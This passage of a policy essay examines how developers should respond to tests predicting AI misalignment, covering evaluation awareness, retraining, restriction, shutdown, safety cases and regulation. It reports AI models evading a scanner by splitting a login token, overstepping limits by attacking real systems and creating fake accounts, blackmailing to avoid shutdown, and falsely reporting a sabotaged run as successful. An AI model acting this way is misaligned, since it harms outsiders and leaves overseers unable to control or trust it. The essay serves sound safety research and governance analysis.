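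A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. By the rule of three, 10,000 runs without an incident would normally rule out rates above 0.03%. If only 400 of those runs show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the record rules out only rates above 0.75% for that behavior.

Testers could try to solve this by looking only at the 400 runs that aroused no suspicion. In the example, they would find about 20 incidents and could estimate the rate at between 3% and 8%. But they can identify those runs only if the model's notes or internal signals reliably reveal its suspicions. Those runs may also have the mildest temptations, because a tempting opportunity helps make a scenario look staged. The true rate under serious temptation could therefore be higher than 8%.

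Flags for a hidden disposition also become less reliable. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a flag was right about 15% of the time. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have flagged recognize it and behave well, a flag is right only about 8% of the time, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the dangerous models don't recognize the test but role-play doubles the false alarms, a flag is again right about 8% of the time. With both errors, a flag is right about 4% of the time, which is slightly too low to justify the restriction that was worthwhile at 15%.

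### Noticing words that somebody else wrote

In some alignment tests, the testers write misconduct into the record of what the model has supposedly said and done, then see whether the model continues it. A model that notices the words aren't its own may stop for that reason. In that case, the testers learn little about whether it would have continued misconduct it had begun itself.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text inserted into their own earlier words in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked a model about harmless preferences, such as independent video games or blockbusters, putting each question in seven wordings and keeping only those it always answered the same way. Then they inserted text arguing for the other answer and asked the model whether anyone else had written any of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 9–35% of the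 insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written.

In about a quarter of trials where the inserted text was in its reasoning or an earlier reply, Opus 4.5 also went back to its usual answer without identifying the insertion. So a model's behavior can change even when it gives the "wrong" answer to a direct question about tampering.

In tests that started from serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. That number is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of serious misconduct by the model and couldn't check how often it would disown them. A model might deny anything that makes it look bad. In coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, and Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. The 88% is therefore good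 evidence that such tests have a problem, but it isn't a detection rate.

### Playing a part

Language models are trained on a lot of fiction. A test scenario with a secret file, an unguarded password and a threat of shutdown resembles a thriller, so a model may continue it like one, with the machine turning against its makers. If the same model would not do this in ordinary office work, the result is a false alarm.

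All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use behaved worse in the tests, which fits this idea. There is less direct evidence that models play the villain. OpenAI looked for a villainous persona in o3's reasoning during the training it studied and found none, although the model misbehaved often in several scenarios. The researchers point out that a test can also mislead if a model correctly recognizes it as an alignment test but wrongly concludes that passing means following every instruction, including a dangerous one.

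A model can also be wrong about what is fictional. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The attempt did no harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

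The institute's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which is hard to explain as innocent role-play. Other companies' models gave similar results.

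Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the excuse is better. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into outsiders' systems. The models had been misinformed, so the break-ins are weaker evidence of a bad tendency, even though the systems were real.

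Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers keep treating misbehavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right for agents with access to real systems, because a model that easily mistakes real people for imaginary ones is dangerous even if it has no harmful goal. But a single bad result from a melodramatic scenario should count for much less if the model does nothing similar in a more ordinary version of the same task.

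### The prisoner and the parole board

A prisoner before a parole board also knows he is being assessed. He knows roughly what the board hopes to hear and has a strong reason to say it, whether or not he has changed. A sensible board therefore gives little weight to his good manners at the hearing and looks at how he has behaved over the years, when no hearing was near. A developer can similarly look at a model's ordinary work.

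Good behavior under observation still has some value. A prisoner who obeys the law only because he is afraid of going back to prison may be safe to release for as long as he is supervised. Similarly, a model that behaves well whenever it expects to be monitored might be acceptable in a system that monitors everything it does. But the OpenAI researchers note that such a model may misbehave whenever it concludes, even mistakenly, that nobody is watching.

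The comparison to a parole hearing is less helpful for interpreting bad behavior. A prisoner knows the hearing is real, so if he threatens the board, it has good reason to keep him in prison. A model that misbehaves in a test may be role-playing, but testers, unlike a parole board, can run the same situation with and without a sign that it is a test.

### Which evidence is still usable?

Comparisons between models avoid some of these problems, but only if the models are about equally aware of being tested. Suppose two models differ only in how often they are aware, and awareness prevents all misbehavior in the runs where it occurs. If the older model is aware in 36% of runs and the newer one in 43%, the share of unaware runs falls from 64% to 57%, and the measured rate of misbehavior falls by only about 11%. If awareness rises from 90% to 96%, the measured rate falls by 60%, although the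 newer model is no better than the old one. Comparisons therefore become much less reliable as awareness approaches 100%.

Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, but they disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of the test. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next-best model, but seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak grading about as much. A developer that looked only at the cheating score would probably overestimate the improvement.

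More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation, which replays real conversations, and all three of their measures came within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. In traditional tests, the direct question produced a "test" verdict about 18 times as often as in real use. The result may slightly overstate how well the method works, since the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue its own old conversations. An unreleased model would have to continue an older model's words, and the study of inserted text suggests that some models would notice.

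Testers can also make staged scenarios resemble real jobs. UK AISI has built tests that imitate the work models do inside an AI company, and used them to check whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Such tests can include temptations that rarely occur in replayed chats, though each temptation the testers add could also help the model recognize the test.

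A developer can observe a model working for the developer's own staff without staging a test. In a sample of such coding work, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. Mistakes in real work have real consequences, so a developer with a worrying forecast would have to start with work in which the model can do little damage, and would need monitors that can follow what the model is doing. UK AISI finds that following a model's actions is getting harder, but that monitors remain useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

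## What does each response do: restricting, retraining, shutting down?

A developer can restrict a suspect model, for example by giving it only low-risk work, or it can retrain the model or stop running it. The choice affects how easily anyone can later find out whether the prediction was right.

### Restricting the model

A developer can restrict a model without changing its weights by limiting who can use it, which tools it can access, what it can do without approval, and how long it can work before someone checks on it.

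Restricting a model to fewer users limits the harm it does before the developer reacts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 tasks, and the developer needs a week to notice and respond. At a million tasks a day, the model would misbehave 2,100 times in that week. If a few hundred approved users gave it 2,000 tasks a day, it would misbehave about four times, which may be enough to reveal the problem. But the developer would also learn about the model more slowly. The restricted model would need 50 days to complete 100,000 tasks, and its approved users may not be typical of later users.

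Restricting a model's tools and permissions removes opportunities to misbehave. A model that can't send email can't send a fraudulent one, whatever its tendencies. But the developer then can't learn anything from its clean record about what it would do with email, and so has to restore permissions gradually and watch what happens each time.

A time limit on unsupervised work helps only if somebody checks the work between jobs, or if the hourly risk rises as a job goes on. If a model has a constant 1% chance of a serious misstep in every hour, a 40-hour job has about a 33% chance of including one, and a two-hour job has about a 2% chance. But twenty two-hour jobs carry the same total risk as one 40-hour job. The hourly risk may well rise during a job, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions.

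Long sessions also let a model spread misconduct over several steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI describes a case in which a scanner blocked its long-running model from using a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while its program was running. The monitor OpenAI added afterward therefore reads the whole session instead of judging each action separately.

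OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. The safeguards also interrupted legitimate work, so OpenAI has been adjusting them. A developer can easily loosen or tighten a restriction like this because the model hasn't changed.

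Limiting a model to the developer's own staff protects customers, but the model then works near the company's code, research and security systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has since required staff to pause any activity that sets off a serious alert from its monitor, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

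Monitors miss some misbehavior, though. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitor reliably caught only eight. With a monitor like that, a month of internal use without an alert is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes OpenAI's pause and its new controls but complains that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned use. This is a fair complaint about restriction in general, because a restricted model keeps its tendencies, and they will matter again as soon as the developer gives it more freedom.

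### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the weights to weaken the tendency itself. The nearest equivalent in detention law, though not a close one, is probably compulsory treatment, such as making a patient take antipsychotic medication. Unlike a doctor, a developer can save a copy first, run the old and new versions side by side, and go back if retraining fails. Besides the expense, the main drawback is that retraining may damage something useful. For example, training that makes a model less likely to work around restrictions could also make it give up too soon on hard problems.

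A developer can also retrain many copies in different ways and keep the one with the best results, but that copy may have done well by luck. Suppose none of 20 retrained copies is any better than the original, but each has a 5% chance of passing the test anyway. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the developer reports only the copy that passed, the retraining will look like a success.

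OpenAI and Apollo Research used retraining to reduce covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately so that they would differ from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

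But the retrained models were also more aware of being tested. The researchers edited the models' chains of thought to see whether this mattered. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the tests.

Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole drop in covert actions. Suppose that o3 was never aware of a test before the training, that awareness prevents every covert action, and that the training had no other effect. To bring the rate down from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have had to be aware in about 97% of runs. That seems too high for o3, though perhaps not for the newest models. In a more realistic test, using conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception by less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI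 measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and the company says it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

Later work shows more clearly how hard such results are to interpret. In March 2026, OpenAI compared o3 before its safety training with the released version. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, the misconduct rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped writing that reasoning down, and the researchers can't yet tell which. The misconduct rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in another scenario, where the model learns that scoring well on a quiz will stop its developer from releasing it.

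Models' replies usually don't mention being tested, even when their internal activity suggests that they could detect it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal signals in six models that separated test questions from ordinary conversations moderately well. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which ones did. In two models whose developer publishes copies from each stage of training, the signal existed before any fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and became clearer after the first round. A developer should therefore measure awareness again after retraining, even if the retraining had nothing to do with tests.

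### Why a failed test is worth less after retraining

A developer can respond to a failed test by retraining the model on similar examples. Anthropic tried this after some of its models, in a test set at a fictional company, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

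Training on close copies of the test reduced misconduct in the test but didn't reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained this way.

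Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the developer loses. Suppose there is an even chance that retraining removed the tendency. A model that has really improved passes the old test 98% of the time, and a model that has only learned how to handle that test passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the tendency is still there is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 0.49$$

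The developer learns almost nothing from a pass on the old test. If the unimproved model would pass a fresh test only 40% of the time, a pass on that test lowers the chance that the model is unimproved to 29%. The old test is still worth running because a failure on it would raise that chance to about 71% in this example.

Even a fresh test starts to lose its value once a developer uses its results to decide how to train the next version. Publication can also spoil a test, because descriptions of it may end up in later models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues chose models for their experiments whose main training took place before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. OpenAI's researchers similarly point out that if a developer turns every incident its monitors catch into a test and trains against it, the misbehavior that remains may be the kind the monitors miss.

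*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows that new tests can reveal misbehavior that earlier ones missed. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0% on the blackmail test and others like it. In a new fictional scenario, it worked at an AI company on an experiment it had objected to. It interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that the run had succeeded.

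These rates don't predict how often the models would interfere in ordinary work, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario mostly by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A new test like this can reveal failures in a model that had a clean score on an older test, but a developer still needs something like deployment simulation to estimate how much those failures matter.

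Passing a test is better evidence when the training differed from the test, because the model can't pass just by repeating what it was trained on. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This reduced misconduct in the tests as much as training on close copies of the tests did, using about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit.

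### Asking the retrained model

A developer could also ask a model whether the retraining worked. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tried this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They first trained the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects too. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they had the models rate themselves on six pairs of traits, such as honest or dishonest, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

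The original models' self-ratings averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.53 after the bad training and fell to 0.19 after the retraining, so the retrained models still rated themselves worse than the originals had. This is some evidence that a model's description of itself can show that retraining has not fully repaired it.

Their answers could also be too reassuring. The table gives averages for the models trained on trivia, where higher is again worse. Choices are what the models said they would prefer to do in imaginary situations. The harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each provocative question, so it exaggerates how bad a typical reply was.

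| Measure | After bad training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in imaginary situations | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Harmfulness of actual replies | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The original models had a harmfulness score of only 0.07. A developer that relied on the retrained models' descriptions of themselves would have thought they were nearly fixed, even though some of their replies were still very harmful. The largest model recovered much better than the smaller ones, with its score falling from 0.80 to 0.18.

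The experiment also suggests that someone could easily undo retraining. Training on only 800 trivia questions with wrong answers made these models much more harmful. If customers can train a model further, or anyone can download its weights, the developer's improvements may not last.

### Shutting the model down

Shelving a model before release or withdrawing it afterward stops it from misbehaving in use and leaves its weights unchanged, but people lose whatever good it would have done. If the developer keeps the weights, it can reverse either decision, and researchers can keep testing the model. But a shelved model produces no record of real use, and if nobody tests it either, its developer has left it, like the English prisoners, with no way to show it is safe.

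A restriction can turn into a withdrawal if the developer can't enforce it. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was reportedly worried about hackers misusing the models, not about the models misbehaving. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). On June 30, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was widely available again and that it was restoring Mythos 5 for a group of government-approved American organizations.

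Shutting down every copy of a model can be difficult. Axios points out that the most powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off. Other companies may also be running the model. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its models through cloud services, some of which set their own retirement dates. Someone may also have stolen a copy. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with valid authorization. These could stop unauthorized copies from running, but every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate.

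A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, pass it on or train it to behave differently. The developer can take down its own copy and warn people, but a forecast of misbehavior is of little use unless it comes before publication. Publication does help with gathering evidence, because outsiders can keep testing the model even if the developer doesn't want them to.

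A shutdown also doesn't undo what a model has already made public. OpenAI quickly closed the submission where its long-running model had published a training method, but at least six record-breaking entries to a public contest still used the method. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also found the method and built on it.

If the developer manages to delete every copy of the weights, this prevents theft but also makes it impossible to retest the model or use it to investigate an old incident. If the prediction was a false alarm, probably nobody would ever find out.

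In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes this as a low-cost first step that avoids permanently ruling out any options. The promise doesn't clearly protect a model that Anthropic shelves before using it much, although that is the kind of model a bad forecast is most likely to affect. It also doesn't cover what happens to the weights if the company fails.

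Anthropic regularly retires old models to make room for new ones, not because it predicts they will misbehave. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives November 30, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 22, 2027 as the planned date for Claude Opus 4.5. After retirement, customers' requests to a model fail, but Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its website, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company hasn't promised the same for other models, because the cost of running old models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing weights costs much less, so expense is rarely a good reason to delete a model, though the risk of theft might be.

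### Can a forecast help to make itself true?

Language models learn from text that includes news reports, research papers and fiction about AI misbehaving. If a developer publishes a forecast that its model will deceive people, later models may learn from it that AI models deceive people.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training small language models from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text. For two others, the researchers added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. For a fourth model, the researchers removed most of the material about AI. They then tested each model with thousands of questions that described an imaginary situation and offered a good and a bad action. Some questions covered the same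 topics as the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had not used to write those documents.

| Training text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of bad AI had a small effect, and only on matched questions. That effect disappeared after the kind of further training developers normally use to make models helpful and safe, although other ways of adding the stories did have lasting bad effects. The good stories had a much larger effect, and much of it survived the further training. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories made bad choices 9% of the time,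 compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These models were small and chose between two written answers, so the results may not carry over to large models that do real work. But Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in larger models. They suspect that models in the blackmail test were behaving like AI characters in science fiction. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for its models, and on stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

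None of this justifies keeping forecasts secret, because customers and regulators need them and the measured harm from text about misbehaving AI is small. A developer can leave its forecasts out of later training data, or add enough examples of good AI behavior to outweigh them.

Threatening to shut a model down may also provoke the misbehavior people feared. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic gives this as one reason for preserving models' weights and interviewing models before it retires them, since a model might react less badly to a retirement that isn't final. Both measures are inexpensive, but Anthropic hasn't yet shown that they change how models behave.

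### When should each measure end?

A measure without a review date can easily become permanent, because nobody has to decide to continue it. The developer should also write down in advance what evidence would lift the measure, so that it can't change the standard after seeing the results. OpenAI has done part of this for its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that the run will stay on hold while smaller runs provide more evidence of alignment, though "more" is very open to interpretation.

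The table lists a suggested review date and condition for each measure. A separate question is how likely the misbehavior must be before a developer uses the measure, which depends on the harms at stake.

| Response | Forecast it suits | Review date | Evidence that would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | Misbehavior at a rate that staff can notice and put right | After 30 days or an agreed number of tasks | A rate in real use below a limit set in advance |
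| Fewer tools or permissions | Misbehavior that is dangerous only with certain tools, such as deleting files | Before restoring each permission | Good conduct with that tool in a sealed copy of the real system |
| Shorter unsupervised work | Misbehavior that becomes more likely as a task goes on | Monthly | Long replayed tasks in which the hourly rate doesn't rise |
| Retraining | A tendency that tests can reproduce reliably | Before release, and again a month after | Good results on fresh tests, with no rise in test awareness that could explain them |
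| Shelving | A serious hidden disposition that testers can't rule out | Every three months, and whenever a better test appears | Proof that a flaw in the test caused the bad result, or good results in more realistic tests |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm that is likely soon from a model already in use | Within a week, then monthly | A known cause, and a repair that holds up in replays and fresh tests |
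| Deletion | Catastrophic harm if anyone runs the model, and weights that nobody can keep secure | Before deletion, by people outside the project | None, because nobody can reverse it |

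## Who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous?

A developer can shelve a model until better evidence appears and then find that the new evidence doesn't show whether the model is safe enough to release. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 3 serious incidents per million replies, and testers have read 100,000 replies without finding one. By the rule of three, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 30 per million, so the regulator can't prove that the model is too dangerous, and the developer can't prove that it is safe enough. The developer may therefore release the model if the regulator has the burden of proof, but must keep it shelved if the burden is the developer's.

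The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is high. If a side only has to show that it is more likely right than wrong, the burden only decides exact ties. Judges put "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, at about 75%. Under that standard, a regulator with the burden must show that the probability of danger is at least 75%, while a developer with the burden must show that it is 25% or less. If the probability is between 25% and 75%, whichever side has the burden loses.

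### Detainees, drugs, reactors and cars

When a state wants to detain someone, it usually has to prove that the person is dangerous. Terry Foucha won his case partly because Louisiana had made him prove that he was safe. Other areas of law put the burden on whoever wants to do something risky.

Under American law, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it. The Food and Drug Administration must refuse approval if the results show that the drug is unsafe, and also if they "do not show that such drug is safe". An inconclusive trial therefore keeps the drug off the market. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Similarly, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "reasonable assurance", though not a guarantee, that the plant won't endanger the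 public.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a car recall before anyone is injured, but it has to show that the car model has a safety defect. In a 1977 case about General Motors carburetors that could leak fuel and start fires, a federal appeals court reasoned that Congress wanted to prevent injuries from known defects, not just respond to them.

A tendency that testers can reproduce on demand is much like a defective carburetor. The defect is already in the model's weights, and the only thing left to predict is when it will hurt someone. The comparison does not hold for a hidden disposition that nobody has observed, because testers have no defect to show.

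Drug companies and reactor builders also know roughly what proof the regulator wants. There is no agreed procedure for proving that a model is aligned, so a developer required to prove it would have to argue about what counts as proof as well as provide it.

### How a safety case works

Engineers usually argue that a system is safe by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases began in safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why they think their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

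Here is an invented example, for a model that handles a million conversations a day:

1. Claim: the developer states what it wants to prove, for a particular use. In this case, the model will switch off its own monitoring less than once in five years.
2. Evidence: testers staged an opportunity to do this 10,000 times, and the model never took it. Company records suggest that a real opportunity comes up about once in a million conversations, or once a day.
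3. Argument: the developer explains why the evidence supports the claim. By the rule of three, the model takes fewer than about 3 in 10,000 opportunities. At one opportunity a day, that is less than one incident in about nine years. The argument assumes that the model behaves in a staged situation as it would in a real one.
4. Challenge: somebody else tries to break the argument. A reviewer finds that the model suspected a test in 9,600 of the runs. The other 400 rule out only rates above 0.75% per opportunity, which would allow almost three incidents a year.

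The claim fails unless the developer finds better evidence. Without the third step, the reviewer might have missed the assumption, because 10,000 clean runs look impressive in a list of test results.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a case about an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one about an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to foresee.

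According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to be aligned, confines it, and monitors it. An employee from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

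Because of the vetoes, the training team has to convince every reviewer. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI and are judging OpenAI's evidence. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of overlooking a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it about 13% of the time. If they all trust the same misleading test, or all want the run to go ahead, the chance could be close to 50%. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the case, but that access doesn't by itself let them reject it.

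OpenAI partly accepts this objection. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledges for the company that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements with independent verification. Lehane also wants the law to require developers to show that they have effective safeguards against misalignment. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a later OpenAI proposal would have developers show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level of capability, but it does not specify the first level or how to pass the check.

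OpenAI has taken on some of the burden of proving that its models lack dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold simply because it couldn't rule this out. But the framework describes most of its levels for "loss of control", the category that includes misalignment, as exploratory. So OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases is least developed for the kind of prediction that alignment tests produce.

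### What may regulators do now?

The European Union has the strongest power. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health or safety. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

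Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may run these tests to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, or to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the documents the developer has supplied aren't enough.

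Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

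The European Commission can stop a model in Europe before it has hurt anyone, but it must supply substantial evidence for the forecast of harm. The developer, though, must already have assessed the risk and kept records. The Commission can also accept a developer's promise to reduce the risk and make that promise binding.

The power has a large gap because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which is when a developer would want to act on a bad alignment test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), Euronews reported that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The exemption may be one reason for their disagreement.

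California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, does not let any authority stop a model because it is predicted to cause harm. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars per violation from a developer that misleads the public about these risks or breaks its own framework.

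A Californian developer therefore writes much of the rule that binds it. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so breaking that promise could be a violation, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so a failed alignment test wouldn't trigger a report.

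The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state act on a forecast. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version dropped the ban and followed California's law much more closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them but won't be able to block a release.

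Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models was about misuse, not misalignment.

### Can a court order developers to stop?

A court can sometimes issue an injunction to forbid conduct before it causes harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the U.S. Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales. The Navy said that nobody had documented a sonar-related injury to a marine mammal there in 40 years of such training. The U.S. Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who want an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, rejecting a lower court's view that a "possibility" was enough. They must also show that they will probably win, that the balance of hardship favors them and that an injunction is in the public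 interest.

The word "likely" matters most when a harm is improbable but enormous. In 1986, Judge Richard Posner had written the choice as a formula much like Kaplan's. A court should grant the order if

$$P \times H_p > (1 - P) \times H_d$$

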